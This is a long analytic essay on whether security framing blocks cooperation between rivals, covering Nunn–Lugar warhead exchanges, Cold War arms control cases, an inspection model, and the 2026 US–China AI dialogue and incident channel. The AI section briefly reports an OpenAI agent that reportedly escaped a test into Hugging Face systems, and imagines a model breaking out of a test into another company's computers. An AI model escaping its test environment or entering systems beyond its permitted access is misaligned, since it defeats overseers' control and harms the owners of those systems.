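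The scientists protected their designs mainly by choosing carefully what to discuss. They discussed containers, transport, lightning, fires and emergency response, all of which affect a warhead from the outside. Olga Vorontsova, of the design centre at Sarov, said they sorted information into three groups: what they could not exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could share, and what they could give to anyone. Arkady Brish, a veteran Soviet weapons engineer, lectured at Sandia after his minister told him to explain the broad approach and leave out the details.

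Taking warheads apart was more sensitive, and the laboratories held only one formal workshop on doing it safely, at Sarov in June 2000. Americans from the Livermore laboratory described a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, that could dissolve explosives stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russian specialists said the United States had given them "a gift". The solvent's usefulness depends on the explosive's chemistry, so the Americans could share the technique without revealing the weapon's design.

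The exchange also produced a prototype for monitoring stored warheads, the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System, which was separate from the Pentagon's inventory database. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes a mock warhead store that opened in Moscow in December 1999. Sandia's Russian counterpart, the institute VNIIA, ran it with Sandia's support. In a demonstration, a crane unloaded a container from a truck. Staff checked the contents, attached a monitoring device and registered the container before moving it to a vault. The device then regularly reported the container's condition to control rooms on the site and 15 kilometres away.

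Engineers could test the whole procedure without using a real warhead or the layout of a real storage site. Sandia and VNIIA also tested each other's monitoring systems and found they worked similarly. In a much larger follow-up project, TOBOS, specialists from the Russian defence ministry tested the Russian system in storage, on vehicles and on trains at a military research centre near St Petersburg. The ministry later used some of the technology at its own facilities, according to Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA.

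This record supports Ding's argument that regular technical work builds the trust needed for sensitive cooperation. But most of the help the participants describe did not extend to the inside of the warhead, so their accounts are weaker evidence that trust made it possible to share devices built deep inside it.

Ding dates the end of this cooperation to 2007, while the roundtable participants say the agreement lapsed in 2005 and remember the last projects finishing by 2009. The participants disagree about why it ended. Several Americans blame their own side for adding arms control, more laboratories and more federal supervision to a programme that had worked because it was narrow. Rodion Voznyuk, of the Snezhinsk centre, said Russian authorities rejected work on computer models of dismantlement because it came too close to secrets. From 2006 the governments also argued over American proposals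 on liability and intellectual property, and the dispute left the laboratories without a legal basis for new contracts.

### Did American money help Russia rearm?

Critics of Nunn–Lugar worried that each dollar spent on destroying old weapons would free a Russian dollar for new ones. The aid freed only the money Russia would otherwise have spent on the same work. If Russia would have paid for a tenth of a $100 million project itself, for example, the aid freed $10 million. In 1993, when Russia could not pay its bomb designers on time, the share it would have paid was probably small for fences and storage and larger for missiles that a treaty required it to destroy. That share must have grown as the Russian economy recovered.

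The laboratory exchanges helped the Russian arsenal more directly, and this was partly intentional. In a March 1996 directive, President Clinton set out to support the safe maintenance of the Russian stockpile as well as its reduction, and to preserve the competence of the scientists responsible for confidence in both countries' weapons. The two governments were negotiating a comprehensive test ban, and neither would give up testing if it expected its warheads to become unreliable. Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian nuclear official, said that joint work on basic physics gave no practical solutions for warheads but had a "positive impact" on the Russians who maintained them.

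The US government did set limits on the exchanges. Mikhailov left a meeting with O'Leary believing the United States would supply modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce departments blocked the transfer, and the dispute strained relations for years.

### Unequal access and the Russian exit

The United States was paying, so its officials expected to see the results. Russia had no similar programme at American weapons sites. Vorontsova said the difference in funding hung over the warhead exchange "like the sword of Damocles", although Russian laboratories paid for some of the work. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president who had started the early projects, blamed American companies and former officials for exploiting the Russians, and the government for wasting money. He thought "nuclear tourism" had made the Russian security service less cooperative.

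By 2012 Moscow was ready to end Nunn–Lugar. According to Digges (2013), it complained that the Americans were learning too many military secrets and treating Russia as a charity case, and that Russia was liable for almost any accident, even a terrorist attack. That October Moscow refused to renew the agreement and said it no longer needed the money. An official called the American approach "very aggressive and intrusive", according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (2013).

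The agreement expired in June 2013. The two governments signed a narrower replacement, under which Russia took full responsibility for protecting its warheads, according to an American statement in Scoop's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. In December 2014, after the seizure of Crimea had badly damaged relations, Russian officials ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security in Russia.

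Moscow's exit supports the view that Russia had accepted intrusive terms because it was poor. The exit does not mean the programme failed, since the submarines stayed destroyed and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan remained free of nuclear weapons. The protection of warheads and material in Russia was less certain to last, because it depended on Russia continuing to pay for guards and maintenance after the Americans left.

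### A rival in collapse

Nunn–Lugar is a weak counterexample to the claim that security framing always prevents cooperation with a rival, because the rivalry was already fading. In December 1991 Washington was more afraid that Moscow would lose control of its weapons than that it would use them, and Russia's new leaders wanted Western help. A government in that position may let foreigners into military sites that Khrushchev had refused to let them photograph from the air.

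The Russians who took part disagree about how much the money mattered. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, said his institute began with two motives, curiosity and "materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts were a great help. Voznyuk denied that economics was the main reason and stressed the wish to talk to American colleagues. Later events give both views some support. Russia turned down the aid once it could pay for the work itself, but in 2008, when the country's finances were much better, the head of its nuclear agency still proposed a new agreement on joint research.

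Some cooperation also continued well after the worst of the collapse. Russia installed much of the warhead inventory system after 2000, and Vladimir Putin personally supported it in 2001. The Russian state was recovering by then, and the project protected Russian secrets better than most. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) argues that nuclear cooperation can still improve American security during wider competition, but expects few opportunities soon because of Russian and Chinese behaviour.

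The 1988 tests are better evidence about cooperation between equals. The Soviet Union still had its full arsenal, and each country admitted the other's scientists and instruments to a nuclear test at its own site on the same terms. Twenty-five years earlier, they had failed to agree on a handful of inspections a year. The access was easier to accept because it was reciprocal, and because each side exposed only one planned explosion and could filter what the other measured. But Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy, and his government, which let the Americans drill at Semipalatinsk, was much less committed to secrecy than the one that had refused Open Skies.

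## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

Between 1946 and 1991, officials in Washington and Moscow judged nearly every proposal for cooperation by its effect on national security, yet they adopted some and rejected others. Security framing alone therefore cannot explain the results. Six other conditions might:

- both sides see a danger that they share;
- the measure leaves the main military contest largely untouched;
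- each side can carry it out, and check on the other, without exposing secrets;
- a body with authority over the weapons or forces concerned runs it and has a counterpart on the other side;
- sceptics inside the security establishment get something in return for accepting it;
- national leaders give it political cover.

The table covers five measures that failed and five that went ahead. "One side" means that only one government clearly met the condition, and "not needed" means that there is no record of serious opposition to overcome.

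| Measure | Outcome | Shared danger | Contest untouched | Secrets safe | Owner with counterpart | Sceptics compensated | Leaders' cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Failed | Partly | No | No | No | One side | One side |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Failed | Partly | No | No | No | No | One side |
| Surprise Attack Conference, 1958 | Failed | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
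| Comprehensive test ban, 1958–63 | Failed | Partly | No | No | One side | No | Partly |
| PALs for China, 1982–99 | Withheld | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hotline, 1963 | Adopted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Adopted | Partly | Partly | Yes | One side | One side | Yes |
| Basic PAL information for the Soviet Union, 1962–63 | Shared | One side | Yes | Yes | One side | Not needed | Unclear |
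| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Adopted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One side | Yes |
| Nunn–Lugar, from 1991 | Adopted | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one condition, whether secrets stayed safe, separates all the successes from all the failures. All five failures would have exposed something one government badly wanted to hide, while four of the five successes exposed almost nothing. The fifth, Nunn–Lugar, let Americans into Russian military sites, but Russia withheld the most sensitive information and eventually ended the programme, partly because it thought the Americans were learning too much.

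### What inspectors learn besides the answer

Arms races are so expensive that two rivals should often prefer a deal that preserves their relative strength and saves the money. The usual explanation for why such deals are rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) add in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states refuse because the inspectors would also learn where the bases are, how good the other weapons are and how to attack them.

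Coe and Vaynman model this with one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let S be what the deal saves the two sides together, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be the gain from having the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the watching state can deter cheating if

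(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ. To meet the transparency requirement, the watching state therefore needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an attempt.

A security requirement also sets an upper limit on inspection. Suppose that inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of detection would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. Any inspections with a 44 to 60 percent chance of detection would then work. If the new weapons were worth 80 instead of 60, the watching state would need a 67 percent chance of detection, and no level of inspection would meet both requirements.

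Rivals can limit arms without inspectors if satellites and spies already provide enough information. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so nobody needed inspectors to count them. A civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could watch it closely enough. Britain refused inspection partly because it would reveal how low British war stocks had fallen. Khrushchev later gave a similar reason for keeping inspectors out of the Soviet Union. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the wider problem of limiting a technology that also has valuable civilian uses.

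The two test bans are the best evidence in the table for this argument. The same governments failed for years to agree on a comprehensive ban, which needed inspectors, then quickly agreed on a ban that didn't need them. A general Soviet dislike of inspectors does not explain the failure, because Moscow had accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where inspectors would see nothing important to Soviet defence. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1963 American analysis, according to which the Soviets mainly worried that access to their territory might give the Americans more targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

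Open Skies shows the security requirement on its own, because the observation itself was the problem. CNA points out that cheating would have been obvious, since a government would have had to refuse a flight.

Coe and Vaynman wrote about limits on weapons, but secrets can also leak when one side helps the other. American engineers might have revealed some if they had explained a modern PAL to China. That risk cannot explain the whole Chinese case, though, because Washington did not give China even the basic account that Moscow had received, and sharing that account carried no such risk.

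### A freeze, a missile treaty and a change of mind

Coe and Vaynman's other Cold War examples help test the argument beyond these ten measures. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on each side, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately thought they could not accept them either. Eight years later the two governments reached an agreement without inspectors in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). American satellites could by then count missile silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. The Soviet Union had also done much to close a large American lead, which a freeze in 1964 would have locked in.

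The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of land-based missiles, required inspectors because the missiles were small and moved around on trucks. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal factory. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, American inspectors used a scanner to measure the second stage of each missile without opening its container. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, so inspectors used the second stage to tell them apart.

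The Soviet change of mind owed less to technology. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected to inspections of conventional forces because the Americans would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders had concluded that the armed forces were hiding incompetence more than military secrets, and they outvoted him.

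This complicates Coe and Vaynman's theory. If leaders who already want an agreement are more likely to decide that inspections are harmless, then the risk of exposure is partly a result of politics. Engineers can reduce a real risk, as they did with the scanner at the missile plant and the filter used in the joint nuclear tests of 1988. But a government can also decide that the risk was never as great as its officers said, as Akhromeev's defeat shows.

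### Conditions that some successes lacked

None of the other five conditions fits the cases as well. Every measure the superpowers adopted at the height of their rivalry left the contest between them untouched, or nearly untouched. CNA found the same in its study of the 1964–66 talks that opened the way to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States gave up a planned NATO nuclear force that might have brought West Germany closer to the bomb, and the Soviet Union accepted the nuclear arrangements NATO already had. Each side avoided an outcome it feared, and neither gained on the other. But PALs would not have changed the contest between the United States and China either, and China did not get them. Leaving the contest unchanged therefore makes agreement easier but is not enough to produce it.

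The condition for success should be that one measure relieves a danger on each side, even if the two sides fear different things. In 1963 Kennedy worried about a Chinese bomb, while Khrushchev worried about a West German one and wanted to isolate Beijing. A single treaty served both purposes. At the Surprise Attack Conference, both delegations said they feared surprise attack, but each side's remedy would have weakened the other. For each of its cases, CNA asked whether the two governments believed they faced a common threat. It answered no for Open Skies because each regarded the other as its main adversary. By that standard, the answer for the hotline would also be no, although both leaders had just been through the same crisis.

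A counterpart body matters mainly for measures that someone has to keep running, such as the navies' annual reviews and the guarding of Russian warheads. The limited test ban did not need one, because each government could simply stop testing in the atmosphere. Disclosing the PAL idea did not need one either, since it took little more than a speech and some conversations. A counterpart also cannot make up for a lack of permission. Los Alamos had a willing partner in the Chinese weapons academy, but Washington restricted the exchanges and then strongly discouraged them.

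Sceptics need compensation only when a measure takes something from people who can block it. There is no sign that anyone had to offer the military anything in return for supporting the hotline. The limited test ban required the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to give up atmospheric testing, and they demanded four safeguards in return. A concession that wins over one side's generals can make the proposal unacceptable to the other side's generals if it puts their country at a disadvantage. Kennedy gave the Chiefs laboratories and underground tests, which required no Soviet concession under the treaty. Baruch's timetable protected American military interests by letting the United States keep its bombs until a late stage, but this would have put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

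Leaders' support was not enough, since Open Skies failed even though Eisenhower proposed it himself. Some measures also started without much of it. Congress pushed for Nunn–Lugar more than President Bush did, and Sandia National Laboratories began working with Russian weapons scientists before there was a formal agreement. Each measure could succeed only if nobody with the power to block it did so. That is a weaker condition than active support, though a treaty that must pass the Senate usually needs a president to defend it.

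### Did relations have to improve first?

Fear of war led the two governments to the hotline and the PAL disclosures before their relations had improved much. The Americans first described their locks in December 1962, and Moscow accepted the hotline the following April, two months before Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University. For these two steps, the dates count against the possibility that a thaw between the superpowers explains both the steps and the conditions that seem to have produced them.

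The limited test ban and the Incidents at Sea Agreement fit the thaw explanation better. Khrushchev called for the limited ban three weeks after Kennedy's speech, and Moscow left the American offer of naval talks unanswered until détente was under way. Bad relations could also set back a promising negotiation, as happened after the U-2 affair in 1960. Better relations helped the two governments sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but they could keep it working after relations worsened. Their navies went on meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of KAL 007.

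Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* instead links agreements to political upheaval inside a rival state, which makes outsiders less sure of what that state will do. A government that was 90 percent certain its rival would cheat may become much less certain, without deciding that the rival is now a friend. An agreement then becomes worth the risk, provided that monitoring is strict. This account fits the INF Treaty and the joint tests, both of which came while Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy. It fits 1963 less well, since neither country had recently changed course at home and that year's agreements required no inspectors, though Vaynman allows that states sometimes reach agreements in stable times. Upheaval also did not help in 1955, when Stalin had been dead for two years and Khrushchev was still consolidating power.

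A War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of cases finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. But Gallagher (2019) warns in *Rethinking the Unthinkable* that technical accounts of arms control neglect the quality of relations between the leading powers. The warning applies to the table above, because a list of a measure's features cannot show how relations affected when leaders were willing to consider a proposal at all.

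### Competition by other means

Governments may also sign arms control agreements to gain an advantage over their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims, each based on a different view of what causes wars. People who blame militarism want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, as Schelling did. People who blame aggressive states want to keep those states weaker, so they look for agreements that favor their own side. *Competitive Arms Control* (Maurer, 2022), which draws on newly opened archives, argues that American leaders used the talks of 1969–72 to steer the nuclear competition toward areas where the United States was stronger.

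The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against incoming missiles, shows how one agreement can serve several of these aims. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, wanted a defence system with 12 sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not fund the rest, and then supported strict limits to keep the Soviet Union from building defences that the United States would not match. When Congress seemed willing to pay for more, his department asked for four American sites to every Soviet one, but the treaty allowed each side two.

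Officials who wanted stability got a limit on a technology they considered dangerous, while those who wanted an advantage kept the right to do research, to run and test a small system, and to withdraw if the country's supreme interests required it. Maurer thinks the bargain worked because the first group wanted restrictions immediately and the second was willing to wait for better technology and a friendlier Congress.

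Competition also influenced some of the earlier measures. McNamara argued that a test ban would help to preserve the American lead, and American naval intelligence defeated a proposal for fixed distances at sea because they would have favoured the Soviet Union. But an advantage for one side does not explain why the other side agreed. Maurer suggests several possible reasons: one side may be deceived, a weak leader may want the political credit, each side may gain in a different area, or the two may make different forecasts. In the test ban and the naval agreement, each side seems to have gained something different.

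The PAL disclosures and Nunn–Lugar are harder to describe as competition, since both aimed to give Moscow firmer control of its own weapons. Nunn–Lugar did have a competitive side, because it also destroyed missiles and submarines that had threatened the United States. But an American who only wanted a weaker Russia would not have paid for better fences around Russian warheads. Coe and Vaynman object more generally to Maurer's argument. They argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to spend less to get it, so the wish for an advantage does not explain why rivals so seldom agree to limits.

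The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), citing the strategist Colin Gray, goes further than Maurer and ridicules the idea that hostile governments "actually are willing to limit the capabilities they deem critical" to their goals. The measures adopted before 1985 mostly support the Institute's view, since none of them took away anything Moscow regarded as essential. But they also show that the two sides could still agree on much else.

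### Learning and public pressure

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) argues that the superpowers learned to manage their rivalry, though unevenly across areas such as the control of weapons, the spread of the bomb and the stability of the arms race. In Nye's account, learning and agreements affect each other. Governments can also learn from a rival without any agreement. A Pentagon official told Nye that the US Air Force had decided it might be safe to keep missiles on trains at their bases after watching the Soviets do it.

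Learning helps to explain the form of the hotline and limited test ban agreements, but the Cuban crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China better explain why they came in 1963. Proposals narrowed between 1946 and 1963 in a way that looks like learning. Baruch wanted to control the whole nuclear industry, Eisenhower wanted to photograph whole countries, and by December 1962 the Americans were offering a telegraph link that did not require agreement on anything else. But by 1963 American officials had known of the ideas for both agreements for more than four years. Governments could also draw the wrong lesson, as Western officials did when they expected the surprise attack talks to repeat the success of the test ban experts' talks.

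Public pressure had its greatest effect on nuclear testing. In April 1958 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, advised Eisenhower that only concrete action would correct the picture of the United States as a militaristic nation, and that progress on testing was the key. Four months later Eisenhower agreed to suspend tests. Pressure could bring leaders to negotiate, but it did not determine what they should agree on, and it sometimes encouraged them to perform for an audience. By the spring of 1955, allies and voters were pressing so hard for a summit that Eisenhower could no longer avoid one. The day before he announced Open Skies at the summit, he asked the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, whether inspection of airfields and missile factories would be possible. Zhukov agreed in principle. Eisenhower had not mentioned aerial photography, and CNA suspects that he was setting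 the Soviets up to reject something they had seemed to favour.

For the other measures, the public mattered little or was hostile. Few people outside the two navies followed the naval talks closely, and Congress passed Nunn–Lugar when aid to Moscow was unpopular.

### Ten cases are not many

CNA compared three cases by asking seven yes-or-no questions about each. One question recorded the outcome, which left six possible explanations. If the answers had been decided by coin toss, each explanation would have had a one in eight chance of matching all three outcomes, and the chance of at least one match would have been about 55 percent (1 − (7/8)⁶). With ten cases, that chance would have been below 1 percent.

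That figure makes the table look more reliable than it is, because the ten cases are not independent. Nine involve the same two governments, the two test bans came out of one negotiation, and the hotline and the PAL disclosures both followed the Cuban crisis. If the ten cases carry only as much information as five independent ones, the chance that at least one of six meaningless conditions would fit them perfectly rises to about 17 percent. The entries are also judgements made with hindsight. Anyone who knows that Khrushchev rejected Open Skies will find it easy to conclude that the proposal threatened Soviet secrets.

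The choice of cases is also biased towards success. People remember the hotline and Nunn–Lugar because they succeeded, while a proposal that a defence ministry rejected in its first week may be recorded only in a classified file. Such proposals are the most likely to show security framing doing damage. Vaynman has counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, a much broader record of success, but no comparable list exists of the agreements that officials considered and dropped. The cases here therefore probably make cooperation between rivals look easier than it was.

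The evidence from inside each case is more useful than the totals. Dropping underground tests from the test ban removed the need for inspectors, and agreement followed within days. Moscow accepted the hotline four months after it was separated from the plans for general disarmament. In both cases, one feature of the proposal changed while the rivalry and the officials stayed largely the same.

### Which versions of the claim survive

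Security framing does not always prevent cooperation with a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty while each treated the other as a mortal threat, and American officials defended both measures at the time as ways to make their country safer.

The probabilistic claim that security framing makes cooperation less likely remains unresolved. Fulbright's complaint that senators treated flexibility on inspections as softness on communism supports it, as does the collapse of the Chinese laboratory exchanges after the Cox Report. However, in autumn 1991 Congress refused money for the Soviet Union as aid and then approved a smaller sum as defence, which is evidence against it. There are too few similar proposals without security framing to compare success rates. But officials could argue for helping the other side when they described the danger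 as an accidental war or a stolen warhead, and usually not when they described only the other side's strength.

The depth version, that security framing allows only narrow agreements, fits the cases best, though there is a competing explanation. The INF Treaty is an important exception, because it had both sides destroy missiles they had spent years building. But it came after Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy, so it is weak evidence of what was possible under Khrushchev or Brezhnev.

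The competing explanation is that deep agreements usually need inspectors, and inspectors expose secrets however officials describe the agreement. A Soviet government that had described arms control purely as a service to humanity would still have had missile sites to hide. But security bodies also influence which secrets are considered dangerous. Secrecy hid the US Air Force's error about Soviet earthquakes, and Soviet generals presented their own disorder as a military secret. Security framing can therefore limit how deep an agreement goes by making exposure seem more dangerous than it is.

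### Did narrow measures keep the arms race going?

Critics can accept all this and still object that the narrow measures did harm by making the arms race easier to live with. Maurer reports a related charge, that arms control talks merely ratify the existing balance of forces. The arms race did continue. Coe and Vaynman quote a widely cited estimate that the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

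The charge is most convincing for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, since public pressure fell once the explosions were out of sight. But the treaty did harm overall only if continued protests would have produced a better one. Nine years of protest had not done so, and the fallout would have continued in the meantime.

PALs and the naval rules also made the competition more comfortable for the people conducting it. But neither relieved much public pressure for disarmament, because few voters were thinking about coded locks or signals between ships. Without these measures, the two sides would probably have kept the same weapons and fleets, with less protection against an unauthorized launch or a collision.

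## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both were also trying to protect their lead in the technology, so the agreement is a test of whether rivals can reduce risks in a field they treat as a security matter. By 5 December 2026, neither government seemed to have announced that the channel was working.

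### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the two sides also had different aims. The American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance. Beijing seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate change.

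That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to this, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine.

The talks then lapsed. A former American official quoted in the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recalled urging President Trump's incoming team to continue them, but the team was "far more laissez-faire". That changed in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed officials in both capitals. The two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May, after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed on talks between the two governments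 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

This sequence counts against the claim that security framing prevents cooperation. The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until its officials began to see a particular model as dangerous. But the evidence comes from unnamed officials and from a man who had promoted the earlier talks. Relations were also improving for other reasons, and Trump and Xi met three times in 2026.

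Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the American side of the new talks. Reuters described them as the first official talks in Trump's second term devoted only to AI (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The negotiators left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi endorsed an AI dialogue and an incident channel at the White House later that week, and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

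### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published the American account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) repeat its main points. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, published Beijing's version a few hours later as the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

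| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two versions match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording together. They differ most in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout, as does its report on the Shenzhen meeting.

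The difference could affect what the channel covers. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, although Trump uses the term for AI in general. Under the usual meaning, a government could argue that it had no reason to report a malfunctioning military drone because the malfunction was not an "SI incident". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, but that they did not go into a definition.

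The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), carried on the website of the State Council, China's cabinet, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His appeal covers all AI, but it is not a joint commitment.

Bessent described something narrower and firmer, telling CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him speaking first of "any military decisions" and then ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions", which leaves the scope unclear. A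 drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish might break the first rule but not the second. Xinhua's report on the meeting mentions no understanding on military AI. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### What exists so far

Neither government has said which office will run the channel. Bessent negotiated it, but that doesn't mean the Treasury would run it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not publicly explained who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

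The two governments also have not defined an incident. Washington's original proposal covered AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. In November Bessent spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. An official could not tell from either description whether to report, for example, a model that broke out of a test and entered another company's computers but did no lasting damage. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

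It is also uncertain whether the exchange due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI there, but Xinhua mentioned neither the dialogue nor the channel in its account of their meeting. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

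Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives one reason why leaders can agree on a channel and then get little from it. Each government needs agencies that can evaluate models, set alert thresholds, balance economic against security interests, and authorize a response. Without them, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". The paper accepts that distrust and competition matter more, but unlike those factors, a lack of capable agencies explains how cooperation can stall even when both leaders want it.

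### Reasons given in Washington and Beijing

Bessent defended the dialogue much as American officials had defended the hotline in 1962. He said it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", while the two countries went on competing for supremacy in AI. He described the danger as an accident or a misreading, which the United States would work with its rival to avoid.

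Trump was less enthusiastic. Before the September summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and said China agreed. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, supported dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen Trump again rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

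These objections limit how deep any agreement can go, which fits the depth version of the claim about security framing. But only part of the resistance comes from fear of China. An administration that opposes regulating AI at home and through international bodies would probably resist strict limits even if it had no rival.

Xi's language was further from security framing. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He also called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. China would benefit if the United States stopped guarding against it, since Washington is denying it advanced chips. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complained in September that China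 had not set out a clear public agenda, which let the United States shape the discussion. It still saw reason to talk, citing a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got out of a test and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Some Chinese state media and analysts were more suspicious, arguing in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times (2026)).

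The choice of negotiators also points away from security framing. The National Security Council helped lead the American side in 2024, and the Treasury did in 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September discussion within consultations on trade. A defender of the claim could cite the move to an economic ministry as a sign of desecuritization, and say that the talks succeeded because security officials had lost control of them. But Bessent still proposed a channel for national security threats, and alarm about a dangerous model had revived the talks. The case therefore involves both securitization and desecuritization, and the talks have produced too little so far to show which mattered more.

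### Competition alongside the talks

Both countries kept competing while they negotiated. In July 2026 the United States was already restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China and was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's best models (Quartz, 2026). The Trump administration had also pressed Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

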